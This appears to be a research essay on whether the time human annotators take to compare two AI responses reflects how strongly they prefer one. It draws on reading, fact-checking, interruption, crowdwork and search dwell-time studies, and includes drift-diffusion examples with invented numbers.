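Jakobi, Kern and colleagues (2025), in *PoTeC*, tracked the eyes of 75 physics and biology students as they read passages from German textbooks in both subjects. The passages averaged 158 words, and the students answered questions about each one. Graduate students reading in their own subject spent an average of 566 milliseconds looking at each word, compared with 663 in all other cases. Most of the difference came from re-reading, which took 328 milliseconds per word for graduate students in their own subject and 412 in the other cases. First-pass times were nearly the same (238 and 251), so knowledge of the subject seems mainly to reduce re-reading.

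Over the 1,160 words of the example pair, a saving of 97 milliseconds per word comes to 113 seconds. The saving is probably smaller for most AI responses, which are less dense than a textbook. The "other cases" also include first-semester students, who may be slower with any academic text. *Reading Russian poetry* (Fokin, Blohm and Riekhakaynen, 2022) compared ten professional poets with ten people who rarely read poems. Expertise affected how long they looked at a word on the first pass but had no detectable effect on total reading time, though a modest difference could easily go undetected with groups of ten.

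Experts may also know what they don't need to read. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) asked 10 professional fact checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates to judge articles about bullying on two medical websites. One site belonged to the largest organisation of pediatricians, the other to a small breakaway group with a similar name. The fact checkers spent an average of 32 seconds on the breakaway group's page before leaving it, and all ten judged the larger organisation more reliable. The historians averaged 88 seconds and the students 100, excluding the two historians and nine students who never left the page. Historians often called both sites reliable, and 60% of the students preferred the breakaway group's site.

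The quickest people were also the most certain, because knowing how to investigate a website made them both quick and certain. The preference-strength view predicts the same pattern, but for a different reason.

### Where knowledge costs time

In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021), three English teachers rated 200 short stories written by people and, a week later, 200 generated by GPT-2. Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, rated the same stories. No story was longer than 150 words.

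| Raters | Human-written stories | GPT-2 stories |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 69.8 s | 87.3 s |
| Crowdworkers | 135.3 s | 91.5 s |

The teachers slowed down on the GPT-2 stories even though they had already practiced on 200 stories. They reported spending time trying to work out what the author could have meant by the strange passages, and they rated these stories clearly lower for coherence and relevance. The crowdworkers were faster on the GPT-2 stories and rated the two kinds of story about equally. Different crowdworkers rated each kind, though, so some of the difference may only reflect who took part. Current models write far fewer nonsensical passages than GPT-2 did, but an expert may still puzzle over a subtle flaw that a novice doesn't notice.

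Professional judgments can take minutes or hours. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts from 44 occupations compared pieces of work by AI models and by human professionals. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives the average as 109 minutes. The attorneys in the study by Yang and colleagues took a median of under two minutes. The *GDPval* experts had reference files to consult and detailed justifications to write. Both groups were practising professionals, so an annotator's expertise tells us little about how long a comparison should take.

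More time can also mean better judgment. *Counting the Bandages* lists a 2025 study in which physicians working with AI took 119 seconds longer per case and scored 6.5% higher on reasoning.

### Checking facts elsewhere

Annotators spend some of the time on other websites. One of Wineburg and McGrew's fact checkers left the article after eight seconds and was away for over a minute. An annotator who does the same adds that minute to the latency, with no activity on the annotation page.

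Checking every claim in a long AI response would take far longer than reading it. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had three annotators check the claims in 170 AI responses to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. The responses averaged 11.3 claims, so a pair of responses would have about 23. If each claim took three minutes, checking the pair would take about 68 minutes. Only a quarter of the claims answered the question directly, and checking just those would take about 17 minutes.

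A long check may also be inconclusive. The researchers supplied an average of nine web pages per claim, but the final label for 29% of the claims was that the evidence neither supported nor contradicted them.

The drift-diffusion model fits fact-checking badly, because the evidence doesn't build up at a steady rate. An annotator looking for a source may learn nothing for two minutes and then find a sentence that confirms or refutes the claim. How long the search takes depends on how hard the source is to find, which has little to do with how much better one response is than the other.

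The way a response is written also affects how long it takes to check. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) compared seven systems, ranging from ones that quote their sources to ones that reword them freely. As the text moved further from its sources, people found it more useful but took up to three times as long to verify the cited information. For a quotation, they only had to check that it wasn't taken out of context, but for reworded text they also had to check that the rewording was faithful. Free rewording could therefore make an annotator both prefer a response and take longer to judge it.

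### Three annotators and one pair

Suppose three people judge the example pair. They all read at 238 words per minute and have a boundary (level of caution) of 1.5. The first paragraph of the 700-word response contains a false claim, and a later paragraph cites a paper that doesn't exist.

- An expert reads the prompt and 100 words of each response, recognises the false claim and stops.
- Another expert, from a neighbouring field, misses the false claim and reads everything. The citation looks odd, so this expert searches for it for two minutes and discovers that it is invented.
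- A novice reads everything, notices neither problem and more or less guesses.

The preference strengths below are invented, and the decision times follow from them in the simple drift-diffusion model.

| Annotator | Preference strength (drift) | Reading | Checking | Decision time | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who stops | 2 | 66 s | 0 s | 0.75 s | 66 s |
| Expert who checks | 3 | 292 s | 120 s | 0.5 s | 413 s |
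| Novice | 0.2 | 292 s | 0 s | 2.2 s | 295 s |

The decision times follow the order the theory predicts, with the strongest preference fastest, but the latencies do not. The expert who checks has the strongest preference and the longest latency, so an analyst who inferred strength of preference from latency would rank this expert below the novice. If the citation had been genuine, the same expert might have been almost indifferent after the same 413 seconds.

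If most experts in a dataset stop reading early, fast choices would coincide with strong preferences, and latency would seem to measure preference strength. The correlation could reverse if most of them check citations, so its sign could depend on whether the instructions ask experts to check facts.

### Expert on one pair, novice on the next

People are experts on particular subjects, so an analyst can't correct for expertise by comparing each latency with the same person's average. That would work only if expertise made a person faster or slower by the same amount on every passage. The students in the textbook study read both physics and biology, so a physics graduate was an expert on only half of the passages.

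In a hypothetical example, a physicist and a biologist each judge one pair of responses about physics and one about biology. Each pair has 1,160 words, and the judges' reading times per word are the averages from the textbook study.

| | Physics pair | Biology pair | Person's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicist | 657 s | 769 s | 713 s |
| Biologist | 769 s | 657 s | 713 s |

The physicist and the biologist both average 713 seconds, so subtracting each person's average doesn't remove the effect of expertise. The physicist still looks 56 seconds fast on physics and 56 seconds slow on biology, and the biologist the reverse. Each pair's average is also 713 seconds, so subtracting that doesn't help either. To correct for expertise, the analyst would have to know how much each annotator knows about the subject of each pair.

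Job titles and years of experience are at best a rough guide to expertise. The historians in the website study evaluate sources for a living, but mostly in archives of printed documents, and only two of the ten worked like the fact checkers online. Seniority can also change which document people prefer. Among Yang and colleagues' attorneys, those with 4 to 7 years of practice picked the document written to the higher standard 74% of the time, compared with 56% for those with 20 years or more, a group of only seven. That document was nearly always the longer one, so the senior attorneys may simply have been less impressed by length.

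### Practice and fatigue

The teachers said they had to rate 10 to 20 stories before they used the scale consistently. Most crowdworkers rated only one or two stories, so Karpinska and colleagues suggest giving them training items first. Much of the timing data from such workers comes from people still learning the task.

Familiarity with the criteria also reduces the time. In *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (2024), undergraduates needed 60 to 75 minutes for a set of answers that their instructor, who had helped to create the scoring guide, finished in noticeably less time. The undergraduates didn't clearly speed up over the earlier exercises, which took about an hour each, but the scoring guide changed between exercises, which could have hidden the effect of practice.

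Suppose practice steadily shortens an annotator's time per pair from 400 to 300 seconds over 50 pairs (invented numbers). If everyone sees the pairs in the same order, annotators will appear to have much stronger preferences on the last pairs than on the first. Giving each annotator a different random order, as Yang and colleagues did with their legal tasks, turns this confound into noise with a standard deviation of about 29 seconds.

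Fatigue could lengthen or shorten the time. A tired person may take in evidence more slowly, which lowers the drift, or settle for less evidence, which lowers the boundary. The table shows what the simple drift-diffusion model predicts for someone who starts with a drift of 1 and a boundary of 1.5.

| State | Drift | Boundary | Mean decision time | Chooses the better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
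| Rested | 1 | 1.5 | 1.4 s | 95% |
| Slower to take in evidence | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 s | 82% |
| Less cautious | 1 | 1 | 0.8 s | 88% |
| Both | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 s | 73% |

How much the person likes each option does not change across the four rows. Fatigue and practice also build up over a session, so their effects can cancel out. An annotator who keeps a steady pace for three hours may be getting better at the task, or may be reading less and less carefully while slowing down in other ways.

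### Pay and caution

Crowdworkers often earn a fixed amount per item, so they earn more per hour if they hurry. Karpinska and colleagues paid $0.20 per story and expected each to take 50 to 55 seconds, or roughly $14 an hour. A worker who took 70 seconds, as the teachers did on human-written stories, would earn about $10 an hour. One worker's median was 13 seconds, or $55 an hour. In *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons* (2021), workers compared sentences for $0.02 a pair, with an expected time of 8 seconds. Their pay didn't depend on their answers, so a worker who took 16 seconds to be careful would earn $4.50 an hour instead of $9. Fixed pay doesn't make everyone rush, since the teachers also received a flat fee.

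In the drift-diffusion model, people who hurry lower their boundary. If a person with a drift of 1 lowers the boundary from 1.5 to 0.5, the mean decision time falls from 1.4 to 0.23 seconds, and the share of choices that go to the better option falls from 95% to 73%. The ratio of mean choice to mean time, which equals drift divided by boundary (v/a), rises from 0.67 to 2. An analyst who assumed that caution had stayed the same would conclude that the preference had become three times as strong. If instructions to be careful instead raise the boundary from 1.5 to 2, the ratio falls to 0.5 and the preference looks a quarter weaker.

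With long texts, though, deciding sooner saves little time. On the example pair, the lower boundary saves about one second, while skipping half of the text saves 146 seconds, so people who are paid by the item gain far more by skipping text.

Many workers apparently don't read the stories. Karpinska and colleagues removed everyone whose median time was under 40 seconds, which is about how long it takes to read a 150-word story at 238 words per minute, leaving almost no time for the four ratings. This removed about 42% of the ratings on average, and between 20% and 72% in individual experiments. In one experiment with human-written stories, the average coherence rating then rose from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' 4.38, while the relevance rating hardly changed. This difference makes sense if the fast workers had skimmed, because judging coherence requires reading more of the story than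 judging whether it fits the prompt.

*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) reports a similar problem in a task about the meaning of "they". The researchers had to discard the work of 23 of 41 crowdworkers for inattention and poor quality, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $41 to $93. Discarding such work matters even more when a study measures time, because otherwise many of the fastest choices would come from people who hadn't read the text.

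## What do interruptions and task switching do to the record?

An annotator who reads both AI responses carefully may still stop halfway through to answer a message. Longer texts leave more time for such interruptions, so the time away increases the effect of length on recorded times rather than just adding noise.

### Which interruptions leave a trace

A web page can record when someone moves to another tab or window and when they return, because the browser signals each time the page loses or regains focus. Survey researchers call such records of how people answer "paradata". *Switching away from web surveys* (Höhne, 2019) shows a raw entry with the timestamps 10,646 and 29,095 milliseconds, meaning the person left about 11 seconds after opening the page and came back 18 seconds later.

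Divided attention on a single screen is harder to detect. Glancing at a chat window beside the annotation page triggers no signal, but clicking on it does, even if the annotator then goes on reading the AI responses, which are still in view. Conversations, television and calls on a separate phone leave no trace in the browser. Survey researchers have long worried about such distractions, and Ansolabehere and Schaffner (2015), in *Distractions*, studied how often respondents are interrupted and what effects this has.

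Mind-wandering is even harder to detect, because the person's eyes stay on the text while their thoughts are elsewhere. In a log it looks like slow reading.

In *What breaks the flow of reading?* (Chevet, Baccino and colleagues, 2022), 69 people read two Sherlock Holmes stories on their own computers at home, which took 84 minutes on average. They listed every interruption on a form and pressed a key whenever they caught their minds wandering. They reported an average of 7.2 interruptions and 14.6 episodes of mind-wandering, or about one lapse every four minutes. Only 3.5 of the interruptions involved a phone, computer or other medium, so a log of window switches would have recorded at most 16% of the reported lapses. The true share is probably lower, since some of those interruptions were on phones and people can't report mind-wandering they don't notice.

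### How often people leave the page

Gould, Cox and Brumby (2013) logged window switches by 22 people doing an online data-entry task. Over about 32 minutes of trials, 13 of them left the task at least once. The mean was 12 switches per person and the median was 6. Absences lasted 16 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 33 seconds. The researchers had warned participants that leaving would reduce their pay, but eventually paid everyone in full.

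In *Diminished control in crowdsourcing* (2016), crowdworkers switched to other tasks every five minutes on average, and less often when the software encouraged them to stay focused after a switch. Williams, Mark and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 full-time crowdworkers and found that the scripts and browser extensions they use to be more productive also break up their work by making it easy to switch tasks.

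Waiting can also lead people to switch tasks. Gould, Cox and Brumby (2015) found this with software that temporarily stops people from continuing (*Task Lockouts Induce Crowdworkers to Switch to Other Activities*). A slowly streaming AI response might have the same effect, and a 20-second delay could then become an absence of several minutes.

People answering surveys seem to leave the page less often. In a German survey of 3,292 people, Höhne found that 15% of those on computers and 9% of those on phones left at least once. The study's slides give a typical absence of about 20 seconds on computers. Baier and Fuchs (2020), in *Page switching in mixed-device web surveys*, cite a mean of 161 seconds from the published version, so a few very long absences probably account for most of the time away. In their own three surveys, between 11% and 33% of people left the page. Décieux (2022), in *Sequential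 On-Device Multitasking within Online Surveys*, found that 25% did so in a probability-based sample.

Asking people whether they switched tasks is a poor substitute for logging the switches. In Höhne's survey, only 5% of computer users said they had done something else on the device, but the log recorded three times that share.

People leave much more often when they have something to look up. Höhne describes another survey that asked three factual questions about the European Union, and between 15% and 46% of people switched away, depending on the device and the answer format. These figures include only absences long enough to find an answer, at least 5 seconds on a computer or 10 on a phone. After adjustment for other differences, people who switched had roughly ten times the odds of answering correctly. For annotators who check facts on other pages, the time away may likewise be the most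 careful part of their work.

### The cost of coming back

An interruption still slows a person down after they return to the task. *Task switching* (2003), a review of experiments with simple tasks, reports that people respond substantially more slowly just after a switch and usually make more mistakes. A chance to prepare reduces the slowdown but does not remove it.

The resumption lag is the time between the end of an interruption and the return to the original task. In a procedural task described in *The Impact of a Mnemonic Acronym on Learning*, the lag averaged 2.0 seconds after short interruptions and 3.7 seconds after long ones. Both are longer than the 0.8-second difference between a weak and a clear preference in the drift-diffusion example.

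Readers also have to find their place, and they often re-read the text before it. Re-reading 100 words adds about 25 seconds. Cane, Cauchard and Weger found in *The time-course of recovery from interruption during reading* that a visual cue marking where people had stopped substantially helped them resume.

The lag is hard to predict for a given reader. In *Individual differences in visuo-spatial working memory capacity and prior knowledge* (2024), 47 people reading a Sherlock Holmes story were interrupted with six unrelated opinion questions. Memory for locations and familiarity with the genre predicted the lag only in combination, and better memory seemed to help mainly the readers who already knew such stories. An analyst therefore can't subtract a standard lag for each interruption.

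People sometimes resume in the wrong place after an interruption. Gould, Cox and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Viability of Online Interruption Studies*, found that this happened about 15% of the time in a data-entry task, both online and in the laboratory. An annotator who resumes too far down an AI response will finish sooner, but may miss a mistake in the skipped text.

### Asking an AI tool in another window

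Annotators may also leave the page to ask a chatbot which response is better. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, logged tab switches, copying and pasting while 250 people answered a survey about drones. They flagged suspected AI use when someone admitted it or their copying and pasting pointed to it. In the five-minute survey, they flagged 8% of people recruited through Prolific, a site for paid research, and 84% of those recruited through Mechanical Turk. The Mechanical Turk figure is now mainly of historical interest because Amazon wound the service down in 2026, according to CloudResearch's *Connect*, a page advertising an alternative.

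The suspected AI users took longer than the others, with a median of 607 seconds against 372, though the difference was not statistically significant. Yet many researchers treat fast completion as a sign of AI use. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of the 44 who had noticed AI use, 28 named unusually fast completion as a sign.

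Using a chatbot could shorten or lengthen the recorded time. An annotator who pastes the example pair into a chatbot and accepts its verdict can finish in less than the 292 seconds it takes to read the pair, while one who reads both texts and then asks for a second opinion will take longer. When the annotator just accepts the verdict, the time contains no information about their own preference, since they may not have formed one.

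Tab switches alone don't identify these people. Xu and Malkin flagged anyone who switched tabs at least as often as there were open-ended questions. The flag matched their other evidence for 80% of people, but labelling everyone a non-user would have matched it for 77%.

Copying is a better clue, but excluding everyone who copies text can remove careful annotators. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) describes a project that discarded annotations if the annotator had selected and copied text. In a comparison of AI responses, that rule would also discard the work of someone who copied the title of a cited paper into a search engine to check that it existed. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) warns against automatic exclusion because people who use assistive technology may also behave unusually.

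### Longer comparisons have more interruptions

Suppose interruptions arrive at random, with an average gap of g seconds of work between them. The chance of at least one during a comparison that takes T seconds of work is

P(interrupted) = 1 − e^(−T/g).

The table uses gaps of 30 minutes, about 12 minutes (reported by the Sherlock Holmes readers at home), and five minutes (found among crowdworkers).

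| Average gap | 60-second comparison | 141-second comparison | 292-second comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 3% | 8% | 15% |
| 12 minutes | 8% | 18% | 34% |
| 5 minutes | 18% | 37% | 62% |

Interruptions add an average of T × D / g to a comparison, where T is the time it takes without interruptions, D is the average length of an absence, and g is the average time between absences. With a two-minute absence every 30 minutes, they add an average of 4 seconds to a 60-second comparison and 19 seconds to a 292-second one. On average, this has the same effect as slowing everyone down by 7%.

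The risk of interruption also depends on how strong the preference is. An annotator who abandons the 700-word response after 100 words spends 141 seconds reading instead of 292, which halves the chance of an interruption at the 30-minute rate. An annotator with a strong preference may therefore have a shorter latency partly because there was less time for an interruption.

A single long break can distort an average. If one annotator in 100 takes a 20-minute break, the mean rises by 12 seconds (1,200 / 100), which is 15 times the 0.8-second difference between a weak and a clear preference. The same break would add 400 seconds to an average over three annotators.

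### What the usual remedies miss

Analysts usually delete very long times, use a statistic that gives them less weight, or stop the clock when the person leaves the page. The table applies two of these remedies to invented cases. Everyone in these cases reads at 238 words per minute unless the table gives another speed, and the table leaves out decision time and re-reading.

| What the annotator does | Latency | With a 5-minute cut-off | With the clock paused |
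|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the example pair without a break | 292 s | Kept | 292 s |
| Reads it at 175 words per minute | 398 s | Deleted | 398 s |
| Reads it and spends 2 minutes on email in another tab | 412 s | Deleted | 292 s |
| Reads it and spends 2 minutes looking for a cited paper in another tab | 412 s | Deleted | 292 s |
| Reads it and talks on the phone for 2 minutes with the page open | 412 s | Deleted | 412 s |
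| Reads a 60-second pair and spends 2 minutes on email | 180 s | Kept | 60 s |

A fixed five-minute limit can remove the times of annotators who read slowly or check facts, along with those of annotators who took a break. It can also keep the time of an annotator who spent two-thirds of it on email, if the total is under five minutes. A higher limit would keep more of the slow readers' times but miss more breaks, especially in short comparisons.

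A cut-off can also remove weak preferences, even if nobody takes a break. In the drift-diffusion model with a boundary of 1.5, about 7.5% of decisions take more than five seconds when the preference is weak (a drift of 0.2), compared with 0.8% when it is clear (a drift of 1). A five-second cut-off would therefore remove weak preferences at about nine times the rate of clear ones, discarding some of the hesitation the analyst wants to measure.

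Another common rule trims times more than two standard deviations above the mean. This limit adapts to the data, but outliers raise it. Suppose 100 comparisons have a mean of 292 seconds and a standard deviation of 60, so the limit is 412 seconds. If an annotator takes a 20-minute break during one of them, the mean rises to 304 seconds and the standard deviation to about 134, so the limit becomes 571. An average comparison interrupted by a four-minute absence, which would take 532 seconds, would then no longer be deleted.

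Baier and Fuchs applied this rule to the number and length of absences, separately for phones and other devices. The remaining values were still skewed, with medians well below the means. *Investigating the Adequacy of Response Time Outlier Definitions in Computer-Based Web Surveys* (Höhne and Schlosser, 2018) compared common outlier rules with records of whether the survey page was active. The rules worked fairly well but missed some people who had left the page, which biased the remaining times.

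One 20-minute break hardly changes the median latency of 100 comparisons. But if a pair has only one annotation, the median is that annotator's latency, including any break. With three annotators and no otherwise unusual latencies, the median includes a break whenever at least two of them have one. For the example pair, at least two will have a break in 6% of cases at the 30-minute rate and 68% at the five-minute rate.

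Medians can also hide useful deliberation. If two annotators take 290 and 295 seconds and a third takes 413 because she discovers an invented citation, the median is 295. It would still be 295 if she had spent an hour and found nothing wrong.

Taking logarithms before averaging reduces the influence of long times without deleting any, though a single interrupted comparison remains an outlier. In the example with one 20-minute break among 100 comparisons, the average rises by about 5 seconds instead of 12 if the other comparisons all take 292 seconds.

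A log scale measures proportional change, so an interruption of a given length has a larger effect on a short comparison than on a long one. A two-minute absence triples a 60-second latency but raises a 292-second latency by only 41%. The signal is also proportionally smaller in long comparisons, since 0.8 seconds of extra deliberation is 1.3% of the short latency and 0.3% of the long one.

Höhne suggests measuring "on-time", which counts only the time when the survey page is active. This works well for the two annotators who read email, but it still counts the time spent on the phone call. It also gives the fact-checker the same time as someone who never questioned the citation. Finally, it includes any re-reading after an absence and excludes reading done while another window has the focus.

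Stopping the clock when nobody touches the mouse or keyboard would catch more breaks away from the computer. But a person reading at 238 words per minute can read 119 words in 30 seconds without touching either, so a 30-second limit would also remove real reading time. This rule also can't distinguish mind-wandering from reading.

Höhne and Schlosser recommend combining records of page activity with a conventional outlier rule. For annotation, the analyst would also need to know why people left the page, because a search for a source and a visit to a shopping site are both recorded as just a departure time and a return time.

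Excluding people who switch away too often creates a further bias against long texts. *Cross-Centaur* (2026), a study of decisions across psychological tasks, drops a person's data for a task if the window loses focus more than five times. Suppose an annotation project used the same rule, with ten comparisons per person and random switches every five minutes on average. It would exclude about 2% of people if each comparison took 60 seconds and about 92% if each took 292 seconds, even though everyone switches at the same rate.

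It is also unclear whether interrupted annotators make worse choices. Baier and Fuchs found no link between leaving the page and the quality of survey answers, but Décieux did. If a choice seems sound and only its time is suspect, an analyst can discard the time and keep the choice.

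## What did search and usability research learn from using time as a signal?

Long before anyone timed comparisons of AI responses, search researchers usually took a long stay on a web page as a sign that the visitor found it useful, while usability testers took a long time on a task as a sign that the product was hard to use. Both groups found that the same number of seconds could mean very different things depending on the person, the text and the task.

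### The 30-second rule

A search engine records which result someone clicked, but not whether the page helped. Dwell time, here the time a person keeps the page open, offers a clue because people tend to leave useless pages quickly. A common rule counts a click as satisfied if the person stays at least 30 seconds. The rule comes from *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search* (Fox, Karnawat and colleagues, 2005), which tested whether search behaviour was associated with people's own satisfaction ratings.

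*Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction* (Kim, Hassan and colleagues, 2014) gives two examples where the rule fails. Someone who searched for "abdominal aortic aneurysm" spent 55 seconds on a difficult medical page that did not satisfy them. Someone who wanted to know what to serve with chicken parmesan was satisfied after 19 seconds.

The rule can also look more accurate than it is. Assessors in that study judged 82.8% of the sampled clicks to be satisfied, so labeling every click satisfied would be right about 83% of the time without using dwell time at all. For a fairer test, the researchers used equal numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied clicks, 3,204 in total. Dwell time alone then classified 57% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

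### Time and usefulness in everyday work

Early studies generally found that people kept useful documents open longer, but most covered a single activity, such as reading news. In *Display Time as Implicit Feedback*, Kelly and Belkin (2004) gave a broader view by following seven PhD students for 14 weeks, using laptops that logged everything they did online. Each week the students sorted pages they had visited by task, using their own labels, and rated each page's usefulness from 1 to 7. They rated 4,845 documents in total.

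Display time was significantly related to usefulness for only one of the seven students, but it differed by task for five of them. One student kept news pages open longer than shopping pages, and another kept news pages open longer than job listings. Some students were also consistently slower than others, regardless of how useful they found the page. Seven people are too few to rule out a weak general link, and average ratings of 4.6 to 6.1 suggest that the students saw relatively few useless pages. Still, these differences are a clear reason not to average times across people and tasks.

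It also shows that measured times can depend heavily on how they are recorded. The logging software on the laptops sometimes failed, so the researchers considered using times from a server that handled the students' web traffic. For the 2,776 documents with both times, the correlation between them was only 0.013. The researchers discarded the server's times and kept the 58% of the data that came from the laptops.

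### When visitors leave

Liu, White and Dumais (2010), in *Understanding Web Browsing Behaviors through Weibull Analysis of Dwell Time*, had far more data. From two weeks of browser logs they took 205,873 pages with at least 10,000 timed visits each. They described the times on each page with a Weibull distribution, which engineers use to model how long machine parts last. The rate at which remaining visitors leave after t seconds is

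leaving rate = (k/λ) · (t/λ)^(k−1),

where λ sets the time scale and k the shape. About 63% of visits end within λ seconds. If k is below 1, the leaving rate falls as the visit goes on.

The estimate of k was below 1 for 98.5% of pages, and λ was at most 70 seconds for 80% of them. On a page with λ = 70 seconds and k = 0.65, the median for educational pages, a visitor who has stayed 5 seconds has about a 2.3% chance of leaving in the next second. After a minute, the chance is 1.0%. Half of the visits to such a page last less than 40 seconds, but the mean is 96 seconds because a few people stay much longer. Liu and colleagues call this pattern "screen-and-glean" because people first check whether a page is worth their time, and those who stay then look for what they need.

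Careful annotators should show the opposite pattern. Hardly anyone can read two long AI responses in the first minute, and the chance of finishing rises as annotators near the end of the text. If an annotation log instead showed many choices in the first few seconds and a falling rate afterwards, a likely reason is that people were screening the responses without reading them.

### Adjusting the threshold to the page

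Kim and colleagues tried to work out how long a satisfied visit should last on different kinds of page. They needed far more clicks than assessors could label, so they counted a click as dissatisfied if the person then rephrased the search, and as satisfied otherwise. This gave them 104,000 clicks, half of each kind. They grouped most of these by topic, type of query and reading difficulty, and fitted separate distributions of dwell time to the satisfied and dissatisfied clicks in each group.

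On easy pages, satisfied clicks outnumbered dissatisfied ones only when the measured time exceeded about 160 seconds. The threshold was about 175 seconds on moderately difficult pages and above 200 on difficult ones. These thresholds are much higher than 30 seconds partly because half the clicks in the sample were dissatisfied, far more than in ordinary use. The measured time also ran until the person's next action on the search engine, so it included any other pages they visited in between.

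The researchers then predicted satisfaction for the 3,204 clicks that assessors had labelled. The "adjusted" features in the table describe how long satisfied and dissatisfied visits to similar pages usually last, and how the actual visit's length compares.

| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dwell time | 57% |
| Dwell time and adjusted features | 70% |
| Topic, difficulty and query, without dwell time | 74% |
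| Topic, difficulty and query, with dwell time | 74% |
| Topic, difficulty and query, with adjusted features | 81% |

Raw time added almost nothing once the model had the topic, difficulty and query, while the adjusted features added seven points. But five of the eleven adjusted features describe only what is normal for that kind of page and don't use the visitor's own time, so some of the improvement may come from better information about the page.

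*Personalizing Information Retrieval Using Task Features* describes a similar result from White and Kelly (2006), who adjusted the time threshold to the task or the user. Adjusting it to the task helped a search system infer which documents were relevant.

### A more precise clock can be less useful

In *Comparing Client and Server Dwell Time Estimates for Click-Level Satisfaction Prediction* (2014), Kim, Hassan and colleagues timed clicks in three ways, again with 1,602 satisfied and 1,602 dissatisfied clicks.

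| What the clock measured | Mean, satisfied | Mean, dissatisfied | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clicked page only | 72 s | 68 s | 51% |
| Everything until the next action on the search engine | 265 s | 179 s | 57% |
| The clicked page and pages reached through its links | 287 s | 155 s | 60% |

The time on the clicked page was the most precise measure of attention to that page, but it differed between the two groups by under 4 seconds, about 2% of a standard deviation. People often got value from a page by following its links, and this measure didn't include the time they spent on the linked pages. All three times together gave 67% accuracy, and adding features of the query raised it to 75%.

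Pausing the clock while an annotator checks a citation in another tab likewise leaves out work that may decide the choice.

### Why a long time can mean liking or indifference

Search researchers treat a long time on a page as a sign that the user liked it, while the drift-diffusion model links a long decision to a weak preference. Both can be right because dwell time and decision time depend on different quantities. A searcher stays on a page as long as it seems worth reading, so dwell time rises with the page's value. An annotator decides once one AI response seems clearly better than the other, so decision time falls as the difference in value between them grows.

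Latency includes both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an annotator scores responses from 0 to 10 and spends 50 seconds on each, plus 10 seconds for every point. The boundary, or level of caution, is 1.5, and each point of difference adds 0.2 to the drift.

| Scores of A and B | Time on A | Time on B | Decision time | Latency | Extra time on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 8 | 140 s | 130 s | 2.2 s | 272 s | 10 s |
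| 9 and 2 | 140 s | 70 s | 1.0 s | 211 s | 70 s |
| 3 and 2 | 80 s | 70 s | 2.2 s | 152 s | 10 s |

The strong preference has the shortest decision time, but its latency falls between those of the two weak preferences. Latency could be long because the annotator liked both responses, or short because both were poor.

In this example, the extra time spent on the better response separates the strong preference from the weak ones. Chang and colleagues' gaze and mouse records fit the assumption that readers spend more time on the better response, but they don't show that a bigger gap in reading time means a stronger preference. The example also leaves out differences in length and reading order.

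### Dwell time with AI-generated answers

Chatbot developers look for signals in behaviour because few users rate anything. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), 372 users of a chat assistant for software developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%) over nine weeks.

The old search rules for interpreting time don't work well for AI overviews, the generated summaries that appear above ordinary search results. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied these overviews using people's own five-point ratings for 554 queries in a laboratory study and 6,589 queries on a commercial search engine. Someone who reads an ordinary result for more than 30 seconds may do so because the overview failed to answer their question or because it made them curious about something else, and the time alone can't show which.

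A rule based on dwell time and a score for the overview's quality had correlations of only 0.20 and 0.29 with satisfaction ratings in the two datasets. Some methods that judged only the query and the text did better, at up to 0.33 and 0.37. The researchers' own method reached 0.41 and 0.46 by having a language model interpret each action in context, including the text of the pages the person opened, before predicting a rating. Context helps, but even this method leaves most of the variation in satisfaction unexplained.

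Wang and colleagues also describe an earlier method for chatbots that counts all user behaviour against the answer. This reverses the search rule, and the method's scores had correlations of about 0.33 with the ratings of AI overviews in both datasets. The relationship may not have a single direction. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025) finds that in information-seeking conversations, the typical gap between turns is non-linearly related to satisfaction.

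Behavioural signals can still be useful for training. Chang and colleagues trained eight small language models on predicted preferences, then had GPT-4.1 mini score the results from 1 to 10. Predictions from the text alone raised the average score by 0.12 points, while predictions that also used mouse records raised it by 0.35. The mouse records included reading times, positions and how far people read, so the gain doesn't come from time alone. The two prediction models also differed in type.

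### Time on task

In a usability test, people carry out set tasks with a product, such as booking a flight, while a researcher records whether they succeed and how long they take. The time measures efficiency, and shorter is normally better because the person just wants to get the flight booked.

Task times are skewed because every task takes some minimum time but a few people take very long. One remedy is to use the geometric mean, which is calculated by averaging the logarithms of the times and converting the result back to seconds. In Kelly and Belkin's study, the natural logarithms of the students' display times had a mean of 2.49, which gives a geometric mean of 12 seconds. If the times followed a lognormal distribution with the observed spread, their ordinary mean would be about 38 seconds.

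The median also resists extreme values, but it uses only the middle of the sample. Jeff Sauro and James Lewis compared the options in *Average Task Times in Usability Tests* (2010) by drawing many small samples from 61 tasks with large numbers of participants. The geometric mean estimated the true median with 13% less error and 22% less bias than the sample median.

The three annotators in the previous section took 290, 295 and 413 seconds. The geometric mean of their times is 328 seconds, which keeps some of the extra time that the median leaves out, but it still includes all the reading time.

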